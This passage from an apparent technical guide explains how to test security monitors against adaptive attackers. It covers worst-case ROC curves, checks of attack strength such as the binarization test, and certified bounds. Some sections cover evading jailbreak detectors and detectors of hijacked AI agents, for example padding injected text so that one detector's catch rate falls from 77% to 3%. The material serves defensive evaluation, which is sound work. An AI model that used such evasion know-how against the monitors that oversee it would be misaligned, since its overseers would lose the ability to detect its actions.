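Let m be the lowest score among the versions of a case that survive step 2. A version escapes at threshold t if it scores below t; otherwise the monitor flags it. If any of these versions escapes, the lowest-scoring one does too, because m is no higher than the escaping version's score. The monitor therefore flags all of them exactly when m ≥ t.

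At any threshold t, the lowest-scoring version therefore escapes whenever any version does, so no other choice of versions gives a lower TPR. The harmless scores stay the same, so no other choice gives a lower curve at any FPR, or a smaller AUC. This holds only for the versions that the testers found, and versions they missed could lower the curve further.

The attacker therefore does not need to know the threshold t. An attacker who can compute scores makes the score as low as possible, and keeping t secret does not protect against that.

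### When the best attack depends on the rule

**Two-sided rules.** An operator might notice that disguised cases have oddly low scores and start flagging those as well. Suppose the running example's monitor flags scores of −2 or less as well as scores of 1.645 or more, which adds 2.3% of harmless cases to its false alarms. If an attacker can lower a score by up to 4, minimizing the score of a harmful case at 2 would bring it to −2, where the monitor would flag it, but lowering it to 0 would evade the monitor. Because the algorithm uses the minimized score, it would overstate the TPR. Testers must instead check whether any version of a case lands between the cut-offs, for each pair of cut-offs. If the two cut-offs always lie at equal distances from a fixed midpoint, the distance from that midpoint works as a single score and the algorithm applies to it.

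**Several monitors.** Suppose two monitors check each case and either can flag it. One version scores 0.2 on the first monitor and 3 on the second, and another scores 1 on both. If both thresholds are 2, only the second version gets through, but if they are 0.5 and 4, only the first does. Taking each monitor's minimum separately would wrongly credit the attacker with a version scoring 0.2 and 1, which nobody has built.

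The problem goes away if a fixed formula combines the scores into one number. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a monitor that checks each action of an AI agent for signs of hijacking. In one setup, a run's score was the highest score of any of its actions. An attacker could then make the run look more innocent only by lowering that maximum.

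**Attackers who maximize money.** A fraudster might be able to disguise a $10,000 payment so that it scores 1.5, or a $4,000 payment so that it scores 0.5. At a threshold of 1.645, both would get through, so the fraudster sends the larger one. At a threshold of 1, only the smaller one gets through. The minimum score is 0.5 in both cases, so the curve correctly shows that some payment gets through, but it doesn't show how much money the bank loses. To estimate the loss, testers have to search again at each threshold for the most valuable version that scores below it.

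Some attackers will also give up if a disguise is too expensive. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) measures a model's security by the minimum cost of evading it, and applies this measure to a Twitter bot detector. If attackers stop when that cost exceeds their gain, as in Hardt and colleagues' game, the algorithm underestimates the TPR.

### A fixed budget or the smallest change

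Attack software usually runs one of two types of attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) calls them fixed-budget attacks, which do as much damage as possible within a limit on the change, and minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that causes a mistake. Computing a ROC curve under attack requires fixed-budget attacks.

In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) tried both attacks on a detector of AI-generated images. The smallest-change attack required a fixed threshold, so they chose one with an FPR of 5%. They altered pixels by the smallest step that an image file can store. Changing 1% of the pixels got half of the fake images past the detector, and changing 4% got about 90% past it. The fixed-budget attack required no threshold. When they allowed changes to 40% of the pixels, the AUC fell from 0.966 to 0.27.

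After running a smallest-change attack at one threshold, testers can sort the cases by the size of the change and read off the success rate for any budget, as Carlini and colleagues point out. To cover every threshold at a single budget, testers can use a fixed-budget attack instead.

A ROC curve drawn from smallest-change attacks can be badly wrong. In the running example, the threshold is 1.645 and the attacker can lower any score by up to 3. A smallest-change attack stops lowering each score just below 1.645, which leaves a TPR of 0.4% at that threshold. If the tester reuses those altered cases at a threshold of 1.5, where the FPR is 6.7%, the monitor seems to catch 69% of them, because the attack stopped while many scores were still above 1.5. An attacker who lowered every score as far as possible would reduce the TPR at that threshold to 0.6%.

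*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of research on attacking classifiers, recommends testing security with fixed-budget attacks and suggests repeating them with increasing budgets. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) describes the same procedure of minimizing the classifier's score under a cap on the changes, then raising the cap to see how quickly performance falls.

### The running example under attack

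In the running example, let the budget b be the most by which the attacker can lower the score of a harmful case. The attacker always uses all of it, so the harmful scores keep their standard deviation of 1 and their mean falls from 2 to 2 − b. The harmless scores do not move. This gives

TPR = 1 − Φ(t − 2 + b) and AUC = Φ((2 − b)/√2).

| Budget | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
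|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.921 | 37% | 64% | 76% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 9% | 26% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.500 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.240 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 1% |

With a budget of 1, the AUC is still a respectable 0.760, but at an FPR of 5% the monitor misses about 740 of every 1,000 harmful cases, up from 360. With a budget of 2, the harmful and harmless scores have the same distribution, and the monitor does no better than chance. With a budget of 3, the curve lies below the diagonal.

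Real attacks rarely lower every score by the same amount, and the average drop does not determine the curve. If an attack lowers half of the harmful scores by 4 and cannot change the rest, the average drop is 2 and the AUC is 0.500, as in the third row of the table. But the TPR at an FPR of 5% is 32%, compared with 5% in that row, because the monitor still catches 64% of the cases that the attack cannot change. Testers therefore need the minimum score for every case, not just the average drop.

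Many papers report an attack success rate instead of a curve. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024) omits this rate because a high value can come from either a strong attack or a detector that was already weak. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by counting only cases that the system judged correctly before the attack. This isolates the effect of the attack but leaves out the cases the system already missed. With a budget of 1, the example monitor misses 59% of the cases it caught before the attack at an FPR of 5%. An attack that lowered a much weaker monitor's TPR from 30% to 12% would have almost the same success rate, 60%.

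### Monitors with random scores

Some monitors use fresh randomness each time they score a case, so the same version gets a different score on every run. Taking the minimum over such scores picks out those that are low by chance. Suppose that this randomness has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the example monitor, whose scores still have a total standard deviation of 1, and that a tester tries 100 versions of each harmful case, none of which makes any real difference. The lowest of the 100 scores will be about 1.25 below the case's average. At an FPR of 5%, the TPR will appear to fall from 64% to about 16%.

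Choosing the version on one set of runs and scoring it again on new ones fixes this. If the deployed monitor scores each case once, the TPR is the share of individual new runs that it flags. Averaging several scores before applying the threshold would measure a different monitor. Using the minimum score over repeated runs is right only if the attacker can resubmit a case that many times.

Attackers can also search for versions that work under most draws of the randomness. Athalye and colleagues did this by averaging over the randomness at each step of the search. One classifier they attacked enlarged each image by a small random amount and added a border before classifying it. Its accuracy was 32.8% under the strongest attack its builders tried. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier in ten out of ten trials.

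With random scores, one attack may no longer be best at every threshold. A version whose scores average 1.0 and hardly vary will nearly always pass at a threshold of 1.645 and never at 0.5. A version whose scores average 1.2 with a standard deviation of 2 will pass 59% of the time at 1.645 and 36% of the time at 0.5. If the noise has the same distribution for every version, the version with the lowest average is still best at every threshold. Otherwise testers have to repeat the search at several thresholds.

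Randomness can also enter when someone sets up the monitor. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. These detectors compare a prompt with a randomly drawn bank of reference prompts. For one model, detection of one family of attacks ranged from 0% to 100% across random draws, while the overall AUC stayed fairly stable. The draws also changed other components, but in a further experiment, changing the reference bank alone changed detection. Each draw is in effect a different monitor, so testers should freeze the one the operator will use. If the operator plans to redraw the bank, testers should try several draws and report results for each family of attacks separately.

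### Attacks that no longer work

Step 2 of the algorithm, checking whether an altered case still does harm, is easy to neglect because it usually takes much longer than computing a score. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the text that an attacker had planted for an AI agent to read, the share of hijacked runs that one detector caught fell from 77% to 3%. But they measured only the effect on the scores and, as they acknowledge, did not check whether the padded text would still hijack the agent. The drop shows that the detector relies on the length of the text, but the 3% does not count as a TPR under attack until someone does that check.

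A failed attack should not go into the harmless sample either. Abbasi and colleagues counted a run as compromised only if the attacker reached the goal, and scored 4,987 unsuccessful attacks separately. When they added these to the harmless cases, one detector's AUC rose from 0.473 to 0.626 because it gave failed attacks lower scores than ordinary runs. An operator may well want to know how often a monitor flags failed attacks, but that rate should be reported separately.

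Automated checks make mistakes, and taking the minimum score over many versions makes it more likely that one of those mistakes determines the result. If a checker wrongly passes 2% of broken versions, and an attack produces 100 broken versions of a case, all with low scores, there is an 87% chance that the checker passes at least one and a broken version becomes the minimum. A person should therefore recheck the versions that the algorithm selects, or at least a random sample of them.

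### Attacks developed on the test cases

Testers may search for the best version of each test case using that case itself, since a real attacker also has the case. If the monitor's scores are deterministic, a version that evades the monitor is a real evasion however the tester found it.

An attack that makes the same change to every case, such as adding a fixed phrase to every message, needs to be developed on separate data from the test cases. If testers develop the phrase on the test cases, it may fit quirks of that sample and work less well on new messages. Carlini and Farid made a small patch that an attacker can paste onto any fake image. They designed it on 5,000 images and tested it on 10,000 others, where it cut the AUC from 0.966 to 0.085.

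### Attacks on harmless cases

The algorithm leaves harmless cases unchanged because an attacker who wants to evade a monitor usually has no control over them. But some attackers want false alarms, which might discredit a genuine photograph or swamp the people who review flags until the operator raises the threshold. Carlini and Farid found that they could make real photographs look fake, but they had to alter just under 7% of the pixels to fool the detector half the time, compared with 1% for fake images.

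Researchers studying the detection of unfamiliar images often attack both classes at once. *RODEO* (2025), for example, raises the scores of normal images and lowers those of outliers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues reported each kind of attack separately, allowing changes of up to 8/255 in each color value. The table gives the AUC for two detectors they tested. The first uses the confidence of a standard image classifier, and the second is their own, trained on attacked images.

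| Images attacked | Classifier confidence | Trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.975 | 0.943 |
| Familiar (harmless) only | 0.448 | 0.837 |
| Unfamiliar (harmful) only | 0.172 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.002 | 0.693 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues note that attacking both classes effectively doubles the attacker's budget. This is also true of the AUC in the running example, which is 0.500 whether one attacker lowers harmful scores by 1 and another raises harmless scores by 1, or a single attacker lowers harmful scores by 2. But at a fixed threshold of 1.645, the TPR and FPR are both 26% when both classes are attacked, and both 5% when only the harmful cases are. Attacking both classes therefore gives the operator five times as many false alarms as before the attack.

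If the threat model includes attackers who want false alarms, testers should attack the harmless cases too, keeping the highest score for each one. They should plot these results as a separate curve, because otherwise the monitor would look much worse than it is to an operator who faces only evasion.

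## Checking that the attack was strong enough

An attack can fail because the monitor is hard to evade or because the attack is weak, and the ROC curve looks similar in either case. In the running example, an attacker who lowers every harmful score by 3 reduces the monitor's TPR to 0.4% at an FPR of 5%. If a tester's attack only finds changes that lower scores by 1, the measured TPR is 26%, and the tester cannot tell from the curve that the attack missed two-thirds of the possible reduction.

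Mistakes in an attack nearly always make the monitor look better than it is. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how they were applied, and the monitor's builders have little reason to look for such errors. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare a claim of robustness to a theorem and the test behind it to a proof. A mathematician can reject a proof for one faulty line without showing that the theorem is false. Likewise, a reader who finds a fault in the attack can disregard the curve even if no one has yet evaded the monitor.

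### Six checks

Most of the checks below come from a checklist in a guide by Carlini and colleagues, who warn against following it mechanically because some useless defenses probably satisfy every item and some of the strongest defenses known in 2019 failed at least one. Several checks involve the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as each part of the input changes. Most strong attacks on neural networks follow the gradient downhill in many small steps.

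1. **Optimize the monitor's own score.** Zimmermann and colleagues found a detector whose builders had attacked only the image classifier that it protected. The builders reported 99% accuracy under attack, and an attack on both parts cut this to below 12%. Testers can plot the monitor's score at each step of the search for a few cases. It should mostly fall. If it hardly moves, the attack may be aimed at something else, and if it jumps around, smaller steps may help.

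2. **Compare with random changes of equal size.** A designed attack uses more information than random guessing, so if random changes evade the monitor where the designed attack fails, the designed attack has a fault. Suppose that each random change shifts a harmful score in the running example by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation 0.3. The best of 1,000 such changes would lower the score by about 1, so a designed attack that lowers it by 0.7 is not working properly. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 random changes per case. If they all fail, that is little comfort, because a million random tries have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a billion.

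3. **Raise the budget until detection must collapse.** With no limit on changes, an attacker can replace a harmful case with a harmless one, so the TPR must fall at least as low as the FPR. For this check only, testers drop the requirement that the altered case still does harm. If the TPR levels off higher up, the search is broken. It is also broken if the TPR ever rises with the budget, since a larger budget permits everything that a smaller one does. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every color value by half its range can turn any picture plain gray, which leaves a classifier guessing at what it showed. That budget may be too small for testing a monitor, which could simply flag gray pictures. The distance from each harmful case to the nearest harmless one is a safer guide.

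4. **Add steps and restarts until the curve stops moving.** If doubling the number of steps lowers the curve, the search had not finished. Carlini and colleagues also advise starting from at least ten random points. On small color photographs, attacks that follow the gradient usually settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, while attacks that do without it may need more than 100,000 queries. Testers should keep the lowest score from the whole search. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that the four most widely used Python attack libraries returned the last version that a standard search reached, even when an earlier version had fooled the classifier.

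5. **Try attacks that need no gradients.** The curve can also stop moving because the search is stuck. Some attacks estimate the slope from scores alone, some use only the flag decisions, and some reuse changes that worked on a similar monitor. These attacks should usually do worse than one that follows the gradient. If they succeed on cases where it fails, the gradient is misleading. Testers need to compare results case by case, because averages can hide such cases. Attacks without gradients have their own weak spots. Those that rely on scores struggle when a monitor reports rounded ones, and in 2019 the best of them did poorly against monitors with random scores.

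6. **Confirm that the attack is active in every condition scored.** For each dataset, budget and version of the monitor, testers should record how many cases the attack changed and how far their scores moved. An attacked curve that coincides with the unattacked one usually means that something did not run. Zimmermann and colleagues traced one impressive result to layers of the network that kept readjusting themselves during the attack. They froze those layers and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, and accuracy under attack fell from 60% to 1% or less. In another test, the attack pushed each picture away from the label that the classifier had predicted instead of the true label. Where the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it.

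### How vanishing gradients make a monitor look robust

Many monitors compute a raw score z and convert it to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of s is s(1 − s), which is tiny when s is close to 1. For a harmful case with z = 20, the slope is about 0.000000002. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks often use, s rounds to exactly 1 and the computed slope is exactly 0. An attack that follows this slope has no direction to move in, so it returns the case unchanged. The monitor then appears robust, even if a permitted change would lower z to −1 and s to 0.27.

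In this example, the attacker can solve the problem by attacking z directly. Squeezing does not change the order of the scores, so z and s have the same ROC curve, but z has a usable gradient. Gradients can also vanish deeper inside a network, where many units output exactly zero over a wide range of inputs. Attackers then need different starting points or search methods that don't use gradients.

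Detectors of unfamiliar images are especially prone to this problem. Two methods for building them, ACET and ATOM, train a network on unfamiliar images that an attack has altered to look familiar. This training rewards the network for keeping its output the same for all images close to an unfamiliar one. The defender wants this, but it also leaves an attacker with little or no slope to follow.

*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced the second method and tested both. The attack could change each color value by up to 8/255 and ran for 40 steps from one random start. Averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images, ATOM's AUC under attack was 0.889 when the familiar images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 0.880 when they came from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. ACET's AUCs were 0.781 and 0.595, respectively.

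Chen and colleagues also ran the attack for 100 steps from five starts. ATOM's AUC fell to 0.838 on CIFAR-10 and 0.823 on CIFAR-100, and its TPR at an FPR of 5% fell from 79% to 73% on CIFAR-10. More search was therefore still lowering the curve, but the size of the drop gave little indication of what a different search would find. They had already aimed their attack on ATOM at the detector's own score, so the first check would not have exposed the problem.

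Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, attacked the models that Chen and colleagues had trained. They allowed changes of only 0.01 of the full range, less than a third of 8/255, but searched much harder:

- They ran one gradient search for 500 steps with five restarts.
- They ran another for 200 steps, halving the step size whenever a step failed to help. It began from seven points, including the grayest version of the picture within the limit, three random versions, and three with a trace of noise.
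- They added a search that used no gradients and made 5,000 queries.

The table gives the AUC before and after the attack, taking the worst result for each picture.

| Detector and familiar images | The other CIFAR set | House numbers | Classrooms | Smooth noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 0.937 → 0.144 | 0.996 → 0.086 | 0.997 → 0.400 | 0.996 → 0.188 |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 0.643 → 0.002 | 0.936 → 0.002 | 0.975 → 0.093 | 0.985 → 0.150 |
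| ACET, CIFAR-10 | 0.912 → 0.805 | 0.953 → 0.876 | 0.989 → 0.950 | 0.999 → 0.983 |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 → 0.002 | 0.902 → 0.000 | 0.960 → 0.021 | 0.929 → 0.003 |

Three of the four detectors did worse than random guessing on every dataset. Only the house-number dataset is also one of the six that Chen and colleagues used, so the averages are not directly comparable, but the smaller limit should have favored the detectors. The table combines the results of all the searches, so it doesn't show which one was most effective.

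The CIFAR-10 version of ACET mostly withstood the attack, so a detector with a flat score can still be robust. But the method did not produce this robustness reliably. When Meinke and colleagues retrained ACET with a different network and different training images, its attacked AUC on CIFAR-10 was below 0.05 for three of the same four collections.

Results also varied widely between conditions. For an ATOM detector that Meinke and colleagues retrained, the attacked AUC was 0.121 on cropped pictures from one collection of scenes and 0.984 on resized pictures from the same collection. The detector may really be that uneven, or the attack may have got stuck on the resized pictures. Averaging the two AUCs would have hidden this difference. There is some evidence that the attacks were generally strong, since in the main tests they brought another detector's AUC within 1.4 percentage points of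 its proven minimum.

Testers who delegate attacks to AI agents should check for vanishing gradients too. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measured how well agents could break published defenses of image classifiers. When the gradient was misleading, the agents kept following it without getting closer to an evasion and never found the right fix. They ran on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which are far weaker than current ones, so newer agents may do better. But an agent's report that it found no evasion still needs the same checks as a person's.

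### Planting an evasion for the attack to find

The six checks look for signs that an attack has gone wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a more direct test, called the binarization test, which hides a known evasion in a modified copy of the classifier and asks whether the attack finds it. It relies on the fact that most neural classifiers have two parts. Many layers turn a picture into a list of numbers called features, and a final layer computes the label from weighted sums of those features. The test keeps the first part and replaces the second:

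1. Take a test picture and draw many random variants well inside the attack's limit on changes, and one or a few variants exactly at the limit.
2. Run them all through the original layers and record the features.
3. Train a new final layer to put the original picture and the inner variants in class A, and the variants at the limit in class B. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this picture.
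4. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the original picture, and record whether it finds any permitted change that produces class B.
5. Give a random search about as many tries as the attack had, and record whether it succeeds.
6. Repeat this with a new final layer for each picture, and compare the two success rates.

The new classifier puts every variant at the limit in class B, and all of these variants are permitted, so an evasion is certain to exist. An attack that fails to find one on many pictures is too weak to show that the original classifier has no evasions. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. For a monitor that scores cases directly, class A would mean "flag" and class B "no flag".

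The test's difficulty needs tuning. Adding inner variants makes the evasion harder to find, and adding planted ones makes it easier. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. If the attack never reaches that success rate, it has failed the test. If random search does nearly as well at that difficulty, the test was too easy for a pass to mean much.

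They also scaled the new layer so that its outputs had a similar range to the original layer's, because very large or very small outputs can defeat a weak attack on their own. Without this step, the modified copy might be easier to attack than the real classifier.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses whose original evaluations were all too weak, and it flagged eleven. Other researchers had already broken nine of those, and Zimmermann's group broke the other two after the test flagged them. One was the defense with the self-adjusting layers, where the original attack found the planted evasion only 4% of the time and the corrected attack found it every time.

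### When a detector guards the classifier

Zimmermann and colleagues adapted the test to systems where an attacker has to fool both a classifier and a separate detector. Their version has two runs.

In the regular run, the testers redraw each planted variant until they get one the detector does not flag, without changing the detector. Some attacks imitate an unflagged picture from another class, so the testers also supply unflagged examples of class B from outside the limit.

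An attack that ignores the detector may still pass this run, because the builders tuned the detector for the original classifier's task and it may flag very little on the new one. If it flags only 5% of altered pictures, an attack that fools the new classifier every time would go unflagged 95% of the time by luck.

The inverted run is meant to catch this. The testers plant variants that the detector does flag and negate its output, so the attack succeeds only if it changes the class and triggers the detector. The attack in this example would now succeed about 5% of the time. An attack that passes both runs must be responding to the detector's output, since it can avoid or trigger a flag as required. For the detector whose builders had attacked only the classifier, that attack failed both runs, with scores of 26% and 63%. An attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored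 99%.

### What a pass leaves open

Passing the binarization test shows that an attack can solve a planted problem, but the real monitor may have evasions that are harder to find. A stronger attack may find them.

Two of the thirteen weak evaluations passed the test. One used the attack that pushed pictures away from the predicted label. The attack code was sound, but the builders had called it with the wrong input. The test could not reveal this error because the new classifier labels its starting pictures correctly, so the predicted and true labels are the same. In the other evaluation, random search found the planted evasion more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

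An attack that fails the test can also be useful. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defenses scored below 95%. An evasion is valid even if a weak attack found it, so a low test score is a problem only when the attack finds no evasions. For those four defenses, the low scores suggest that even stronger attacks may exist.

The method also depends on how the classifier is built. Replacing the final layer is easy when that layer computes weighted sums, but harder when the classifier compares an input with stored examples or models how likely each class was to produce it. Zimmermann and colleagues expect builders of unusual defenses to design their own tests.

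### Monitors that read text

Text is harder to attack automatically than images because an attacker can follow a gradient by changing a color value slightly, but cannot change a word slightly. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, describe attacking text as a search over combinations whose number grows exponentially with the length of the text. They report that automated attacks on language models did worse than human attackers and often fell well short of 100% success even on models with no defense. They conclude that testing with such attacks makes models look more robust than they are.

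An easy control is to run the same attack on an undefended system. If the attack succeeds 40% of the time there and 10% of the time against the defended system, the defense has had some effect. But the attack misses most of the evasions that must exist in an undefended system, so the 10% is weak evidence of what a skilled person could do.

Schwinn and colleagues also warn that raising the budget does not work as a check on language models as it does on image classifiers. Even with no limit on the prompt, attacks needed a lot of manual effort to get harmful answers from some models. A monitor is easier to check, since testers can paste in a harmless message and confirm that the score falls. This shows that the scoring code works, but not whether the search can find a message that is both harmful and unflagged, because nobody knows in advance what such a message looks like.

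Testers could check the attack's strength by planting a weakness and seeing whether the attack team finds it. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying new attacks on models deliberately made insecure. For a text monitor, the builders could add a secret exception to a copy, such as a low score for any request written as a recipe, and give the copy to the attack team. If the team searches with its usual methods and budget and never finds the exception, its failure against the real monitor is little evidence that the monitor is robust. It is difficult to choose an exception that is about as hard to find as the monitor's natural weaknesses.

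Most of the other checks carry over to text with small changes. Testers can double the number of queries instead of the number of steps, and compare the attack with the same number of random rewordings. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) distinguishes attackers who see a model's scores from those who see only its final output. If a search without scores finds evasions that a search with scores missed, the search with scores needs to be improved. The paper assumes attackers have plenty of computing power because it aims to test whether a defense works at all, not how much effort it takes to break.

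*The Attacker Moves Second* still rates human testers as the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defense, though large-scale human testing is expensive. Schwinn and colleagues cite a 2024 study that reached success rates near 100% by starting an automated search from human-designed prompts. A tester with a small budget could therefore pay a few skilled people to write the first evasions, then use automated search to vary them.

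## What the measured curve bounds, and when

An operator wants to know how the monitor will perform in use. The curve measured in an adaptive test is a lower bound on that performance only if real attackers do no better than the testers did. Comparing the measured curve and the performance in use with the worst-case curve, which the best permitted attacks would produce, shows why the condition is needed.

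### Two inequalities

Suppose a monitor flags scores of t or more. The worst-case TPR at t is the share of harmful cases that score at least t in every version the attack set permits. If real attackers and testers both stay within the attack set, then

worst-case TPR ≤ deployed TPR, and worst-case TPR ≤ measured TPR.

If every permitted version of a case scores at least t, then so do the version a real attacker sends and every version the testers found. The harmless cases do not change, so a given threshold has the same FPR on all three curves. The worst-case curve therefore lies on or below the other two, and its AUC is no larger than theirs.

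Neither inequality determines whether the deployed curve lies above or below the measured one. Suppose in the running example the attack set lets an attacker lower any harmful score by up to 2, but the testers only found ways to lower them by 1.

| Curve | Scores lowered by | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 2 | 0.500 | 5% |
| Measured | 1 | 0.760 | 26% |
| Deployed, weaker attackers | 0.5 | 0.856 | 44% |
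| Deployed, stronger attackers | 1.5 | 0.638 | 13% |

The measured TPR of 26% is a lower bound against the weaker attackers, but the true TPR against the stronger ones is half that. To call the measured TPR a lower bound, the testers have to assume that, at each threshold, real attackers get no larger a share of harmful cases past the monitor than the testers did.

This assumption is about all harmful cases taken together, so it can hold even if a few attackers are better than the testers. If one harmful case in ten comes from someone who lowers its score by 2 and the rest arrive unaltered, the deployed TPR is 58%. But skilled attackers can share or sell their methods, and if everyone used this method, the TPR would fall to 5%.

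### What has to hold

The bound depends on five conditions.

1. The attack set covers what real attackers do. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, ran seven detectors on up to 451,514 real phishing pages. One page showed Facebook's logo in capitals and a different font, which a test limited to tiny pixel changes would not cover. Attackers can also start from different harmful cases. One detector, Phishpedia, recognizes logos from a reference list. With an updated list, it caught 88% of pages imitating 110 brands on the list, but its totals imply that it caught only about 31% of pages imitating other brands.

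2. The testers searched at least as well as real attackers will. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a picture of a handwritten eight that a small network still labeled correctly after a 200-step attack with ten restarts. An exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network read it as a two. The checks on attack strength reduce this risk but cannot rule it out.

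3. Harmless cases in use resemble those in the test. Phishpedia flagged 16% of 2,500 legitimate pages, partly because it mistook unfamiliar companies for ones on its list. If harmless scores in the running example rose by 0.5 on average, the FPR at threshold 1.645 would rise from 5% to 13%. Raising the threshold to bring the FPR back to 5% would halve the measured TPR from 26% to 13%, even though the attackers had done nothing new.

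4. The operator runs the monitor that the testers attacked. When Ji and colleagues added newer logos to Phishpedia's list, its TPR on the 110 brands rose from 74% to 88%. The update helped, but it would also void the result of any earlier adaptive test.

5. The tester allows for sampling error. If the monitor flags 52 of 200 attacked cases, the measured TPR is 26%, but a one-sided 95% confidence bound is about 21%. The FPR is uncertain too. Ten false alarms among 1,000 harmless cases are consistent with a true FPR anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. These calculations assume independent cases, and attacks often come in families. In Ji and colleagues' collection, 20% of the clusters of similar pages held 80% of the screenshots, so they took at most 1,000 pages from each cluster.

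### Attackers who use cheap methods

Many security practitioners doubt that real attackers behave like the ones in these tests. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) collected evidence for this view in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none in which an attacker had used gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which had given uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the phishers had used tricks known for decades.

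Skilled people also do well without elaborate tools. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the teams in first and third place used 320 and 608 queries and relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues add that many real systems give attackers little feedback, and that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for network intrusion detectors, where outsiders usually cannot see the gradients or query the system.

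If real attackers use weaker methods than the testers but stay within the attack set, the bound still holds but is loose. The bound can fail if they use simple methods outside that set. For example, a phisher can defeat a detector that relies on logos by deleting the logo from a page, a crude change that a test limited to small pixel changes would not include.

The remedy is to add the low-effort methods to the attack set. The inequalities depend on which versions attackers can send, regardless of whether they computed the changes or guessed them. Testers can collect tricks from past incidents and run them alongside the optimized attacks.

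Some tricks will still be missing. If a share w of harmful cases uses methods outside the attack set, and the measured TPR is a valid lower bound for the rest, then

deployed TPR ≥ (1 − w) × measured TPR.

With a measured TPR of 26% and 20% of harmful cases using an outside method (w = 20%), the monitor still catches at least 21% of harmful cases, even if it misses every case that uses an outside method. However, an operator rarely knows w, because the cases the monitor misses are the hardest to count.

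The evidence about gradients is also weaker than the title suggests. A victim who finds an evasive page usually can't tell how the attacker made it, and Apruzzese and colleagues concede that "we cannot prove it (yet)". Attackers can also search without gradients, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out in reply to this objection.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue more convincingly that a defense can be worth its cost even if it only stops attackers with limited knowledge, since those attackers are more common. A tester can account for this by measuring a second curve for a less informed attacker, as long as the report describes that attacker.

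### Bounding the worst case from both sides

A longer search for attacks can lower the measured curve but can't establish how far below it the worst-case curve lies. To address this, researchers who build detectors of unfamiliar images have also computed a lower bound on the worst-case curve. These detectors flag an image when their confidence in its label is low, so an attacker tries to raise that confidence.

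Meinke and colleagues define the worst-case AUC as the chance that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one after the best permitted attack. Nobody can usually compute this exactly, but two other quantities bracket it:

guaranteed AUC ≤ worst-case AUC ≤ adversarial AUC.

The adversarial AUC is based on the confidence that real attacks reach, and a better attack might reach a higher one. The guaranteed AUC comes from certification, a mathematical proof that no permitted change can push the confidence above a certain value. The true maximum may be lower than that value, so the guaranteed AUC may be too pessimistic.

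A guaranteed curve doesn't require assuming that the testers searched well, because it covers attacks that nobody has found. The other four conditions still apply. For example, a proof about small pixel changes does not cover a phisher who deletes a logo.

### Interval bound propagation

The main results for these detectors use interval bound propagation, a certification method that replaces each number in a network with a range certain to contain it and computes the ranges layer by layer.

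For example, suppose a small monitor takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂). Its suspicion score is s = 2a − b. A harmful case has x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, and the attacker can change each input by up to 0.1.

| Quantity | Unaltered | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| a | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
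| b | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| s | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

The method finds the lower limit of a sum by adding the lower limits of its terms. For a difference, it subtracts the upper limit of the second term from the lower limit of the first. The lower limit of x₁ − x₂ is therefore 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which becomes 0 after taking the maximum with 0. The lower limit of the score is 2 × 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.5, so no permitted attack can bring the score below 1.5.

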